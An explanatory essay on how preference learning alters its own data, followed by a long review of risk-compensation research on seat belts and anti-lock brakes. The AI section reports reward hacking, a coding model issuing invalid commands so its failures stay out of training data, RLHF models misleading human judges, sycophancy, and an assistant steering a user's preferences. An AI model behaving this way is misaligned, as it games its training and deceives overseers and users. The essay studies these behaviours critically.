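# Learning preferences from people whose behaviour the AI system changes

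## How a system that learns preferences changes its own data

Preference learning means inferring what people want from their choices, ratings or comparisons, so that developers can train a system to provide it. Video apps learn from clicks and viewing time. Chatbots learn from thumbs up and thumbs down, and from paid raters who say which of two answers is better. Developers treat this data as evidence of what people already wanted. But as people use an assistant, they find out what it is good at, come to trust it or give up on it, and may start to want things they did not want before. The next data the developer collects therefore partly reflects the effects of the previous version. Preference learning has to allow for this, and how it should do so depends on what has changed.

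### From clicks to a reward model

The paired comparison is the easiest kind of data to follow. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, take an example from a public dataset called PRISM. Somebody asked who the president of South Africa was. One language model answered Jacob Zuma, another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the person preferred the second. From many such verdicts developers fit a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an output. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

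P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one gives 73% and a gap of two gives 88%. To fit the model, developers search for the scores that make the recorded verdicts most probable. The formula uses only the gaps between scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Developers can therefore use comparisons to rank answers, but not to tell whether any of them is good enough. A thumbs up or down is a verdict on a single answer, so developers can fit a model that predicts the probability of approval.

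Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the reward model as a stand-in for people. The language model answers a set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Liu and colleagues describe the usual target as the average score minus a penalty that grows as the model's answers drift from those of the model it started as. Developers need the penalty because the reward model is only an approximation, and training hard enough against it produces answers that score well without being any better, which is called reward hacking. But the penalty only limits change within one round of training. If the developer starts each round from the latest release, small changes within the limit can add up to a large one.

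### Round the loop

Developers collect ratings, fit the reward model, train the assistant, release it, let people respond, and then collect ratings again. Prediction under these conditions is called performative prediction because releasing the model changes the outcomes it predicts.

Meta has documented one turn of this loop. Its chatbot lets users leave a heart on a reply. They do so for only about one message in a thousand, but people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, fitted a reward model to a million examples of replies with and without hearts. They then trained three versions of the assistant, giving the heart score no weight, a little weight or more, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned users to the three. Hearts rose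 by 9.7% with the middle version and by 28% with the strongest. The replies became more cheerful, but their helpfulness scores worsened by 4% and 16%. With the strongest version, the share of replies containing "bye" also rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. Users tend to leave a heart as they close a conversation, so in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average one to have a heart.

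Random assignment makes it fairly certain that the new versions caused the extra hearts, but the test did not measure whether anyone's preferences changed. At the next data collection, the hearts on those goodbyes would enter the training data as new evidence that people like goodbyes.

The loop can run much faster than this. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the code-editor company Cursor collects users' responses to its coding model, retrains it, and releases a new version as often as every five hours. At one stage, Cursor discarded every attempt in which the model issued an invalid command. The model then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept its failures out of the data. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as bad outcomes.

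Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in front of real users than in a simulator, which seems right for code that has to run. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a video recommender trained on users' responses to its own recommendations, describes those responses, without that condition, as directly reflecting real user preferences. In live tests, training on them raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training on a reward model. These tests measured viewing, so they cannot show whether viewing reflects what people want.

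### Sixty per cent, then seventy-five

In an invented example, an assistant has 100 users, and in the first round 60 of them approve of warm, agreeable replies. The developer trains on those ratings, the assistant becomes warmer, and in the second round 75% of ratings approve. In a reward model that predicts approval, the score of a warm reply (the log-odds of approval) rises from 0.41 to 1.10, so the next version will probably be warmer still.

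The new replies may serve the same people better, as the developer hopes, but four other explanations also fit the figure, and the reward model receives the same 75% whichever is true. The developer can partly check by including some saved first-round replies in the second round. If the old replies now also get 75%, something has changed about the raters.

Perhaps nobody changed their mind, and 20 of the 40 users who disliked the warmth stopped using the assistant, leaving 60 approvals out of 80, or 75%. Xiu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*, looked for this kind of departure in the logs of a real smartphone assistant. Among about 14,000 users, an unhelpful response lowered the chance of a return by up to 3.2 percentage points, and the effect was largest after about a day. They also work through a case in which dissatisfied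 users are 30 points less likely to return, so a survey of active users gives 68% satisfaction when the true figure is 60%. With the measured 3.2 points, the same formula gives just under 61%, so one bad answer distorts the survey only slightly, though a long run of them might distort it more.

If departures explain the rise, the designer needs a different sample. Xiu and colleagues recommend drawing it from a fuller list of users rather than from those active in some fixed period. Training on the 80 who stayed would push the assistant further from what the 20 who left wanted. Whether that matters depends partly on where those 20 went. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) models several services that each retrain on their current users, while users drift towards whichever service suits them. In the stable outcomes,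 each group of users settles with one service, and people can be better served than by a single service that retrains in the same way. A user who dislikes warmth therefore loses little by leaving if they can find a blunter assistant.

Or all 100 users stayed, and their preferences and opinion of the replies have barely changed, but 15 more of them now give a thumbs up, perhaps because a thumbs down has come to feel rude towards such a friendly assistant. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2019) describe something similar on an online labour market in *Reputation Inflation*. The share of workers who received the full five stars rose from 33% to 85% in six years. For ten months, employers also gave private ratings that workers could not see, and these fell while the public ratings for the same jobs rose. Using the wording of written reviews as a second measure of satisfaction, Filippas and colleagues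 attributed more than half of the six-year rise to lower standards. Employers said they feared retaliation or did not want to harm the worker.

Few people worry about harming a chatbot's prospects, and on one large chatbot site standards rose rather than fell. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. They kept only models whose versions were fixed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose among returning voters, and it was also higher among later arrivals than earlier ones. Yet in 2024, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model as often at the end as at the start. So the designer in the invented case cannot be sure of the direction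 of the error, because the 15-point gain understates the improvement if standards rose.

When the scale has shifted, the measurement needs correcting. The designer can rely on comparisons, which were more stable, or keep a fixed set of reference items in the stream. Chen and colleagues estimated each month's drift from votes on other models and subtracted it, which cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

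Approval can also rise because of what users believe. The 15 may have decided that the assistant is more reliable than they had thought, and agreeable, confident replies could cause that without any gain in accuracy. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten to judge a program, without telling them whether the model had been through RLHF. Across three set-ups, approval rose by between 6 and 14 points while correctness barely changed, because the judges were more often wrong. In one set-up, they accepted 41% of wrong answers from the model before RLHF and 65% after it. The models were small by present standards, the judges had little time, and judging single answers is only a rough match for the trust that a regular user builds up.

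Rating saved replies again would not expose this error, because the old replies would get the same marks as before and the new, more persuasive ones would look like progress. Someone with more time than the raters had has to check the answers against the facts, and the designer has to stop treating approval as evidence on questions that raters cannot judge. If the new belief is true, nothing needs correcting. Users who have learned which requests an assistant handles well will approve more often, and the only loss is that the logs no longer record what else they would have liked to ask.

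In the remaining case, 15 people who disliked warm, agreeable replies now like them. This is a preference shift, a change in what people want rather than in what they do or how they rate. The ratings are accurate, so better sampling and steadier rating scales will not remove the shift. The designer has to decide whether to serve people's earlier preferences or their current ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant was trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health achieves that better than constantly encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and is content with it, though she might have been horrified by that outcome when she made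 her first request.

### Sycophancy, teaching and consent

The assistant in the invented case is warm, but warmth is not sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users more than the facts or their interests warrant. A kind reply that tells a student her proof is wrong is not sycophantic, while a curt one that lets the error pass may be. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reviews how researchers measure sycophancy. Some tests measure how often a model repeats the user's opinion, or how soon it gives way when the user keeps pushing. Others look for excessive validation of users' desired self-image. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises a study in which 11 models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases.

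Training on people's ratings is an obvious possible cause of sycophancy. The same review cites an analysis of preference data from the AI company Anthropic, in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested open models at successive stages of training and found considerable sycophancy before preference training began. On most benchmarks, preference training often added little or nothing. A designer with a flattering assistant therefore cannot assume that users' ratings caused the flattery. The example conversations that developers chose for an earlier stage may have contributed more. Training on a ready-made set of preferences also differs from many rounds of training on an assistant's own users, so OpenAI's withdrawal of an overly flattering GPT-4o update in 2025 is better evidence about live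 products.

An AI system can change someone's preferences without harming them. A student who has learned some statistics from an assistant will give lower ratings to answers she would have liked a month earlier, because she now knows more, as she wanted. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out that if a person's initial state is the standard, every change looks like harm, even though people change anyway, often for the better. They examine four possible criteria for manipulation: whether training rewards the influence, whether the system can be understood as planning for it, whether the person is unaware of it, and whether it does harm. Much of the difference between manipulation and persuasion is whether the person is aware of the influence, since people who do not know about it can neither consent to it nor resist it.

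One rough test is whether the 15 converts would accept the influence if they were told what the assistant had been doing and why its training favoured it. If encouragement had got them to finish work they used to abandon after blunt criticism, most would probably accept it. If the assistant had steered them towards liking praise because contented people click thumbs-up, they would probably reject it. The test has a weakness, as in Alice's case, because the answer can depend on whether people are asked before or after the influence has worked.

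### The comparison with cars

For fifty years, researchers have measured and disputed how drivers adapt to safety devices. A driver with better brakes may follow the car in front more closely and so lose part of the protection. According to risk homeostasis, the theory that makes the strongest claim, drivers adjust until their risk returns to the level they accept. This research is useful because it covers real roads over long periods and faces the same difficulty, that several accounts of what people did fit the same totals. The comparison is limited, however, because anti-lock brakes work the same way however the driver behaves, so drivers can settle into new habits and researchers can measure the result. An assistant whose developer retrains it on its users changes too, in a direction that depends on how they reacted last time, and the two may never settle. The assistant's ratings also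 come from people it has influenced, whereas crash records do not depend on what drivers think of their brakes.

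## Seat-belt laws, crash records and the risk homeostasis dispute

In 1966 the United States introduced its first car safety regulations, which required seat belts and other safety equipment in every new car. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted at the start of the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023, a chapter in a book on the UCLA school of economics). Peltzman accepted that a belt protects its wearer in a crash, but he argued that drivers who felt protected drove faster or less carefully, and so crashed more often.

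### Trading safety for speed

Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, explains Peltzman's reasoning. Drivers want what he called driving intensity, meaning speed, thrills and recklessness, but it raises their chance of dying. A belt lowers that risk, so drivers choose more intensity, just as people usually buy more of a good when its price falls. This offsets some of the belt's protection, but drivers may still end up safer than before. Pedestrians and cyclists get no protection from the belt, so faster driving leaves them worse off.

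The theory does not predict how much of a safety device's protection drivers will offset by driving faster, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose that driving at speed v is worth b × ln(v) to a driver, so each increase in speed is worth less than the last, and that the expected harm from crashes is h × v⁴. The driver does best at the speed where the gain from going slightly faster equals the added harm, so b/v = 4hv³. Multiplying both sides by v/4 gives hv⁴ = b/4, so the expected harm at the chosen speed is b/4 whatever h is. A device that cuts h by 10% leads this driver to go about 2.7% faster, which returns the harm exactly to its old level. Some of the protection would survive if the value of speed levelled off more sharply, and the harm would rise above its old level if it levelled off less sharply.

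The psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed as a general law that accident rates return fully to their old level after a safety improvement. In his theory, as the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) presents it, everyone has a target level of risk, which is the amount they will accept in exchange for the benefits of driving a lot or driving fast. They compare it with the risk they perceive and adjust their behaviour until the two match. The process works like a thermostat, in that opening a window cools the house for a while, but the heating brings the temperature back unless someone changes the setting. News of accidents provides the feedback, since people who see more crashes become more careful. On this view, better roads, cars and driving skills have no lasting effect on the accident rate, which stays lower only if people are made to want less risk, for example by rewarding accident-free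 driving.

Wilde's favourite illustration is Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries dropped at once, but accident rates returned to their earlier level within about a year. Wilde argues that drivers overestimated the new danger, drove very carefully, and relaxed when they found the roads less dangerous than they had feared. The pattern fits his theory, but it also fits the weaker idea that people take care with anything unfamiliar.

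Risk compensation and risk homeostasis both predict that protected people take more risks. Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues (2023), in *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, distinguished between them by measuring perceived risk as well as behaviour. In more than 4,500 encounters on Paris streets, a tester with or without a mask asked a pedestrian for directions. Pedestrians stood between 1 and 4 cm closer to the masked tester. In a virtual-reality experiment, 64 people came 12 to 18% closer to masked characters than to unmasked ones, and those the mask reassured most came closest. Feeling safer therefore did lead people to move closer, as Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis requires. But when they rated their chance of infection at the distances they had chosen, they still put it 36 to 51% lower with the mask. If they had been restoring a fixed level of perceived risk, they would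 have kept moving closer until the masked and unmasked ratings matched.

### One number for the response

Leonard Evans, a traffic-safety researcher and a fierce critic of Wilde, proposed a simple way to record the size of the response. The formula appears in Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a chapter from one of his books:

actual safety change = (1 + f) × engineering change

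The engineering change is what would happen if everybody behaved as before, and f measures the effect of their response. The example below assumes a device that should cut deaths by 10% in a place with 1,000 deaths a year.

| f | Actual fall in deaths | Deaths per year | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 900 | Behaviour makes no net difference |
| −0.5 | 5% | 950 | People give back half of the gain |
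| −1 | 0% | 1,000 | People give back all of it, as homeostasis predicts |

Values outside this range are possible too. With f at 0.2 deaths would fall by 12%, perhaps because the device reminds people of the danger. With f below −1 the device does harm. Evans puts painted pedestrian crossings in that group, on the strength of a five-year study of 400 marked and 400 unmarked crossings. Cars hit 177 people on the marked ones and 31 on the unmarked ones, and about twice as many in proportion to the number of people crossing. Pedestrians may have trusted the paint more than drivers respected it. (Or perhaps officials painted the more dangerous crossings, in which case the paint is not to blame.)

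The formula describes results without explaining them. A similar coefficient helps to determine whether repeated retraining of a model converges. Researchers cannot observe f directly, so they have to estimate both the actual change and the engineering change, and a mistake in either will look like a change in behaviour. Much of the seat-belt dispute is about such mistakes.

### Peltzman's missing comparison

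The 1966 rules applied to the whole country, so Peltzman had no unregulated part of it for comparison. Instead, he used US accident data for 1947 to 1972 to estimate what would have happened without the rules. As Vrolix describes the method, he related the death rate before regulation to alcohol, the number of young drivers, speed, income, the cost of accidents and a time trend, and projected the result forward. The gap between the projection and the real figures was his estimate of the effect of regulation. He found no gap in total deaths, but deaths had shifted from drivers to pedestrians, and crashes that damaged property had increased. His longer *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) drew a milder conclusion about behaviour, that the evidence was "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

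In a design like this, any error in the projection counts as an effect of the regulations. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructs his time-series equations and finds them too unstable to be useful for prediction. Some of his variables were chosen arbitrarily, some were correlated with each other, and some important ones were missing. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, went further and rejected the assumptions, the model and the data. He argued that evidence Peltzman had left out showed the standards to be effective, and that nothing in the record supported Peltzman's theory of driver behaviour. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the basic model with richer data and found that the safety laws had cut deaths substantially, with little or no sign of offsetting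 behaviour.

The most useful follow-up was Crandall and Graham's *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (1984). They extended the series to 1981 and allowed for factors that Peltzman had not, including the weight of cars, the share of driving on rural roads and motorways, and the share of truck traffic. They found some offsetting behaviour, in the form of extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too little to cancel the lives saved inside cars. They wrote that the engineering effects "appear to swamp the behavioural responses".

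These studies used much the same national record but reached different answers, largely because they chose different variables. With a few decades of figures from one country, researchers can hardly separate the effects of half a dozen things that were changing together. National death counts also do not record how people drove. Peltzman has since conceded much of this. In a later interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he calls his paper "a primitive piece of work" that he would ask an undergraduate to redo, though he says his critics accept the basic theory and dispute only the size of the response.

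### Who puts the belt on

Laws requiring belt use make a better test than rules about equipment because different places passed them at different times, but they introduce a selection problem. *Restraint-Use Laws, Use Rates, and Field Effectiveness* (Evans, Science Serving Society, 1991) reports seven estimates of how much more often unbelted drivers crash than belted ones, with an average of 53%. When a law raises belt use from a low level, the people who start to buckle up are therefore mostly careful drivers who were already less likely to crash. Evans calls this selective recruitment.

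Selective recruitment can look just like risk compensation. Suppose a law raises belt use from 20% to 40%, and a belt cuts its wearer's risk of dying by 41%, the figure Evans uses. If belted and unbelted drivers were equally careful, deaths among the people covered should fall by 8.9%. Accounting for selective recruitment reduces the expected fall to 6.7%. A researcher who took 8.9% as the engineering change and then observed a 6.7% fall would calculate f as −0.25, and might conclude that drivers had offset a quarter of the benefit, though nobody had changed how they drove. Developers make a similar sampling mistake when they train on the ratings of users who stayed and forget those who left.

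An effect of 6.7% is also hard to detect. In a state with 300 such deaths a year, it amounts to 20 lives, while chance alone typically moves the yearly total by about 17. Evans thinks this partly explains the early enthusiasm for risk compensation. Campaigners had promised very large savings, and when the totals barely moved, people looked for a reason.

### Pedestrians and cyclists

Researchers avoid some of these problems by counting deaths among people whom a belt can't protect. If belted drivers become more careless, more pedestrians and cyclists should die. The geographer John Adams has argued for decades that this happened in Britain. In *Pater knows best?*, he maintains that belt laws do not save lives, partly because exaggerated claims for belts make people feel safer and so encourage them to take more risks. He also says that even some leading supporters of the British law now accept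 that it led to more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists.

Britain is a good test case because belt use jumped from 40% to over 90% when the law took effect in January 1983. At Parliament's request, the statisticians Andrew Harvey and James Durbin analysed monthly casualties from 1969 to the end of 1984. According to Vrolix, they found 23% fewer casualties among car drivers, but 7.8% more deaths among pedestrians and 13.4% more among cyclists. They were cautious about the cause, and had less than two years of data from after the law. The drivers' figure is a serious problem for the claim that the law saved nobody. Evans's formula for selective recruitment gives a fall of about 26% in driver deaths for such a jump in belt use, which is close to Harvey and Durbin's 23%, although their figure also covers serious injuries.

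Adams instead compared the casualties caused by vehicles that the law covered with those caused by vehicles it did not. He found that the covered vehicles accounted for a larger share of fatal crashes after the law. Shannon and Szatmari later reanalysed the same data. His result held when they adjusted for the type of road and the age of the victims, but part of the increase disappeared when they adjusted for how far each kind of vehicle travelled.

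American data at first seemed to match the British data. William Evans and John Graham compared the 50 states from 1975 to 1987 and found that belt laws were associated with about 8% fewer deaths among car occupants. But in states with secondary enforcement, where police may fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for something else, pedestrian deaths rose by 8.7% and cyclist deaths by 14.3%.

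Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, used records of how many people actually wore belts in each state from 1983 to 1997, which most earlier researchers lacked. They also allowed for the possibility that death rates affect belt use as well as the reverse. People are more likely to buckle up where the roads are dangerous, and states with rising deaths may campaign harder for belts. Economists would call belt use endogenous here, meaning that it partly depends on the outcome it is supposed to explain, or on something else that drives the outcome. To deal with this, Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time and used only the changes in belt use that belt laws had produced, reasoning that the timing of each state's law depended on its political calendar rather than its death rate. The table gives the change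 in deaths per mile driven that went with a 10% rise in belt use.

| Method | Car occupants | People outside cars |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison across states | +1.1% | +1.6% |
| Each state compared with itself | −0.5% | −1.2% |
| Only changes in belt use due to laws | −1.3% | −0.4%, not distinguishable from zero |

In the first row, belts seem to increase deaths both inside and outside the car. Earlier researchers who used belt-wearing data had found the same thing and taken it as support for Peltzman. They included Garbacz, who had found no such support in 1985. In the last row, the apparent harm disappears. A developer who compares heavy and light users of an assistant could similarly blame it for harm it didn't cause, if people turn to it most when they are already in trouble.

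The last figure is not distinguishable from zero, but given its standard error, it could plausibly be anything from about −2.8% to +2%. At the top of that range, raising national belt use from 68% to 90% would lead to about 280 more deaths a year outside cars. Cohen and Einav estimate that the same rise would save between 1,500 and 3,000 lives. Their estimate is much lower than the federal government's 5,536, but they attribute the difference to how the government measured belt use rather than to belted drivers taking more risks.

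They also report a result that they cannot explain. When they left out belt use and looked at the laws directly, deaths outside cars were about 9% higher under primary enforcement, where police can stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, but no higher under secondary enforcement. This conflicts with Evans and Graham, who had found their increase in the secondary states. The 9% increase also disappears in a different version of the equation. If belted drivers were killing more pedestrians, the increase would probably show up more consistently.

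Even if the higher estimates are right, most of the benefit remains. In those years, about 35,000 car occupants and 5,000 other people died on American roads annually. An 8% fall in occupant deaths would save 2,800 lives a year, and a 9% rise in other deaths would cancel about a sixth of that gain, or 450 lives. This may still be unjust, because the people harmed are not the ones protected, and this part of Adams's argument does not depend on homeostasis being true.

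### Watching the drivers

Another approach is to measure driving from the roadside. Researchers did this in Newfoundland before and after its seat-belt law, with neighbouring Nova Scotia for comparison. They recorded drivers' speeds, their following distances, the gaps in traffic they accepted when turning, and what they did at yellow lights. Newfoundland's drivers did not take more risks on any of the four measures after the law. A longer study in England had more mixed results. Eight or nine months after the law, drivers took sharp bends more slowly than they had a year earlier, but women, unlike men, drove faster on straight two-lane roads. Speeds on four-lane roads and following distances did not change.

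These observations test the mechanism directly, which crash totals cannot do. But observers see only what happens at their chosen sites, and they cannot tell whether a driver is paying attention. They may also miss a small change that matters. In the calculation above, drivers cancelled a 10% gain in safety by going 2.7% faster, which is less than 3 km/h for a car travelling at 100 km/h. Roadside measurements have to be precise to rule out a response that small, and are much better at ruling out a large one.

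Averages over all drivers could obscure a response among the few who never wanted to wear a belt. ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless*, a column in a workplace-safety magazine, describes a Dutch experiment in which habitual non-users wore belts on real roads at the experimenter's request. With the belt on, they drove faster, followed other cars more closely, changed lanes at higher speeds and braked later for obstacles. Wilde also cites this experiment, which is probably the best evidence that belts can make some drivers bolder. Drivers like these are the last to start wearing belts when a law requires it. The columnist, who had run an earlier study with go-karts, concludes that compensation is real but does not cancel the benefit of protection.

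Police records cover far more drivers, with less detail about each. In *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) matched every speeding ticket issued in Israel in 2018 to 6,318 car models, which covered 2.6 million cars. They studied three systems that warn drivers when they drift out of lane, get too close to the car in front or approach a pedestrian. Models with one of these systems had roughly 11 to 14% more speeding tickets, after allowing for the number of cars, the distance driven and the type of car. When the researchers added parking tickets as a sign of how readily a model's drivers break rules, the link held only for models whose drivers also got parking tickets.

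Vertlib and colleagues read this as adaptation among drivers who are prone to violations. They may be right, but the records are for car models, not individual drivers, so nobody knows whether the same drivers got both kinds of ticket. The data also cover only one year, with no earlier period for comparison. People who like to drive fast may buy newer and better-equipped cars, and the data cannot distinguish that from drivers speeding up because they feel protected.

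### A target that nobody can measure

The evidence so far counts against a full return to the old level of risk, at least for seat belts. The first reply from Wilde's defenders concerns how to measure the accident rate. Evans counts deaths per mile, which in the United States were more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988. Wilde accepts that accidents per kilometre have fallen a great deal, but his theory is about accidents per hour on the road and per head of population. He says that the rate per head has shown no downward trend once one allows for periods of high unemployment. This reply has some merit, because people who can travel more safely may choose to travel so much further that their chance of dying on the road in a given year does not fall.

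But deaths per head and deaths per hour change in proportion only if people spend a constant amount of time on the road. If people travel twice as far at the same speed, and each mile is half as dangerous, deaths per head stay the same while deaths per hour halve. For deaths per hour to stay constant despite a tenfold fall in deaths per mile, Americans in 1988 would have had to travel ten times as fast on average as in 1921. Deaths per head also fell in Cohen and Einav's data, because total deaths stayed roughly level from 1983 to 1997 while the population grew.

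Wilde can answer that the target level of risk has moved, since in his theory it depends on economic and cultural conditions. Perhaps richer people want to take fewer risks. But he gives no way to measure the target apart from the accidents it is supposed to explain, so he can attribute any lasting fall in deaths to a lower target and any lack of change to homeostasis. He can also answer that people compensated in some way other than their driving. In *Risk homeostasis theory*, Hoyes, Stanton and Taylor list three routes by which people might restore their level of risk: changing how they drive, switching to another means of transport, or avoiding the danger altogether. Wilde adds a fourth in his account of a hypothetical safer cigarette, where smokers smoke more and make up for it by giving up other unhealthy habits. All of these are possible, so a researcher who finds no change in driving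 would have to check the others before rejecting the theory. Hoyes and colleagues found little empirical support for the three-route version.

Evans complained that the theory kept changing, and that a journal's special issue on it made about as much sense as one on whether the earth is flat. His criticism is fairer to the later versions of the theory, but it seems too harsh on the early one, which made a bold prediction and drew attention to drivers' motives when most researchers were studying their skills.

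Wilde also argues, more practically, that incentives work. He cites a review of more than 120 evaluations of workplace safety programmes, in which rewards and recognition generally did better than engineering improvements. This is a good reason to try incentives but weak support for homeostasis, which requires engineering improvements to have no lasting effect, not just a smaller effect than incentives. Wilde admits that rewarding people for having no accidents can also lead them to hide minor ones.

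### When to expect a response, and how large

In a 2000 lecture to injury-prevention specialists, James Hedlund proposed four conditions for predicting whether people will compensate for a safety measure (summarised by Vrolix). People must notice the measure. It must change how the task feels or how safe they think they are. They must have a motive to change their behaviour, such as wanting to arrive sooner. They must also be free to change it, which drivers largely are because police enforce few traffic laws strictly. If any condition is missing, compensation is unlikely.

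Belts meet the first condition and usually the last, but they are weakest on the second. A belt makes no difference to an ordinary journey, and the chance of dying on any one trip is so remote that lowering it gives a driver little to respond to. Evans remarks that the prospect of a $20 fine does more to control speeds than the link between speed and death. The reinforcing beams inside car doors are at one extreme, because hardly anyone knows about them. Evans found no case of a measurable response to a change that road users could not see. Brakes, tyres and engines are at the other extreme, because the driver feels the difference every time.

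An experiment with engine power shows how large the response can then be. Evans and Robert Herman asked drivers waiting at a junction to judge the last moment at which they would pull out in front of an oncoming car. Full acceleration made 0.50 seconds more safety margin available than a restricted engine did. The drivers used up 0.37 seconds of this, about three quarters, by accepting shorter gaps. If safety changed in proportion to the margin, f would be about −0.74. Swedish drivers with studded tyres likewise took a bend faster than drivers without them, but not fast enough to use up all the extra grip.

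The response to belts is much smaller. Evans puts f between −0.1 and 0.2, so a law that should cut deaths by 10% would cut them by 9 to 12%. This range is his judgement, not a calculated interval, and it rests mainly on what happened to people inside cars. Counting the harm to others in Evans and Graham's results would lower f for all road deaths to around −0.2, and the least favourable reading of Cohen and Einav's results gives a similar figure. No good study of belt laws finds an f near −1, which would mean a complete offset. The strongest case for one comes from a trial of anti-lock brakes, which randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without them and found no overall difference in crashes.

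## Field trials of anti-lock brakes and driver assistance

Hard braking in an emergency often locks a car's wheels, and the car then spins or slides straight on, however the driver steers. An anti-lock braking system (ABS) senses when a wheel is about to lock, then releases and reapplies its brake many times a second, so the driver can brake hard and still steer. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) describes track tests by NHTSA, the US road safety agency, in which cars with ABS kept straight in all 494 emergency stops. With the system off, they slewed round in 72 of 88 stops on a slippery road sealant. Evans, in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, cites a forecast from German crash data that fitting ABS to every car would cut severe crashes by 10 to 15%.

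But drivers can feel better brakes, and long before ABS existed, psychologists expected drivers to respond to them. Evans quotes a 1938 article that argued better brakes would not make driving safer, because a driver soon learns the new stopping distance and keeps the same margin relative to it.

### The Munich taxis

*Improved safety through improved technical measures?* (Aschenbrenner and Biehl, 1994) directly tested risk homeostasis through its prediction that ABS would not reduce accidents in the long run. Aschenbrenner and Biehl chose ABS because it had done well in tests but few drivers had it yet. They randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cabs with or without ABS and collected accident records from 1981 to 1983. In 1985 and 1986 they gathered data on acceleration, driving behaviour and attitudes.

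Random assignment deals with the main weakness of the seat-belt studies, where careful drivers were the first to wear belts. Taxi drivers also spend all day in traffic, so they had plenty of time to learn what the brakes could do.

The researchers found no overall difference in crash rates between the two groups, as homeostasis predicts. But the groups had different types of crash, and Evans notes that the crashes ABS seemed to cause were less severe than the ones it seemed to prevent, so ABS probably reduced the overall harm.

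The behavioural data suggest that drivers did respond. *Evaluation of In-vehicle safety devices* (Färber, Färber and Popp, 1998), a review for Germany's road research institute, reports that the Munich researchers found riskier and more aggressive driving with ABS. Drivers also overestimated ABS. Many said it shortened braking distances on any road surface, and some thought it improved control in bends even when they were not braking. In NHTSA's tests, ABS shortened stops by 14% on wet asphalt or concrete and by only 5% on dry concrete, and it lengthened them by 28% on gravel.

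Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways in which drivers might offset the safety benefit of anti-lock brakes, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating their safety in certain conditions. Neither of these quite fits Wilde's thermostat model. A driver who misjudges what the brakes can do may take more risk than before without choosing to, and will get no feedback to correct the mistake until something goes wrong.

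The crash result is also weaker evidence for a complete offset than it first appears. A trial like this would need more than 2,000 crashes in each group to distinguish a 6% fall in crashes from chance. Evans thinks the Munich data were too imprecise to reveal a fall of about 2%, his own rough estimate of the benefit. The behaviour measurements came at least a year after the last crash records, so they cannot show that the riskier driving caused any particular crash.

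### American crash records

Evans based his estimate on seven General Motors models that did not offer ABS in 1991 but had it as standard in 1992. He compared the ratio of wet-road to dry-road crashes for the two model years, because ABS should help most on wet roads. In Texas, the cars with ABS had 579 wet-road crashes and 3,118 dry-road crashes, against 1,219 and 4,865 for the cars without it, so the ratio was 26% lower with ABS. But the ratio was also about 10% lower for other 1992 models than for other 1991 models. Adjusting for that difference left a reduction of 18% attributed to ABS. Across five states the reduction was 10%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points.

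Evans and his colleague Gerrish also studied rear-end collisions. On wet roads, cars with ABS were 32% less likely to run into the vehicle ahead but 30% more likely to be hit from behind, perhaps because they stopped faster than the driver behind could. This suggests another explanation for the Munich result. A taxi company's records include both kinds of crash, so shorter stops could prevent some crashes and cause others, leaving the total about the same even if nobody drove less carefully.

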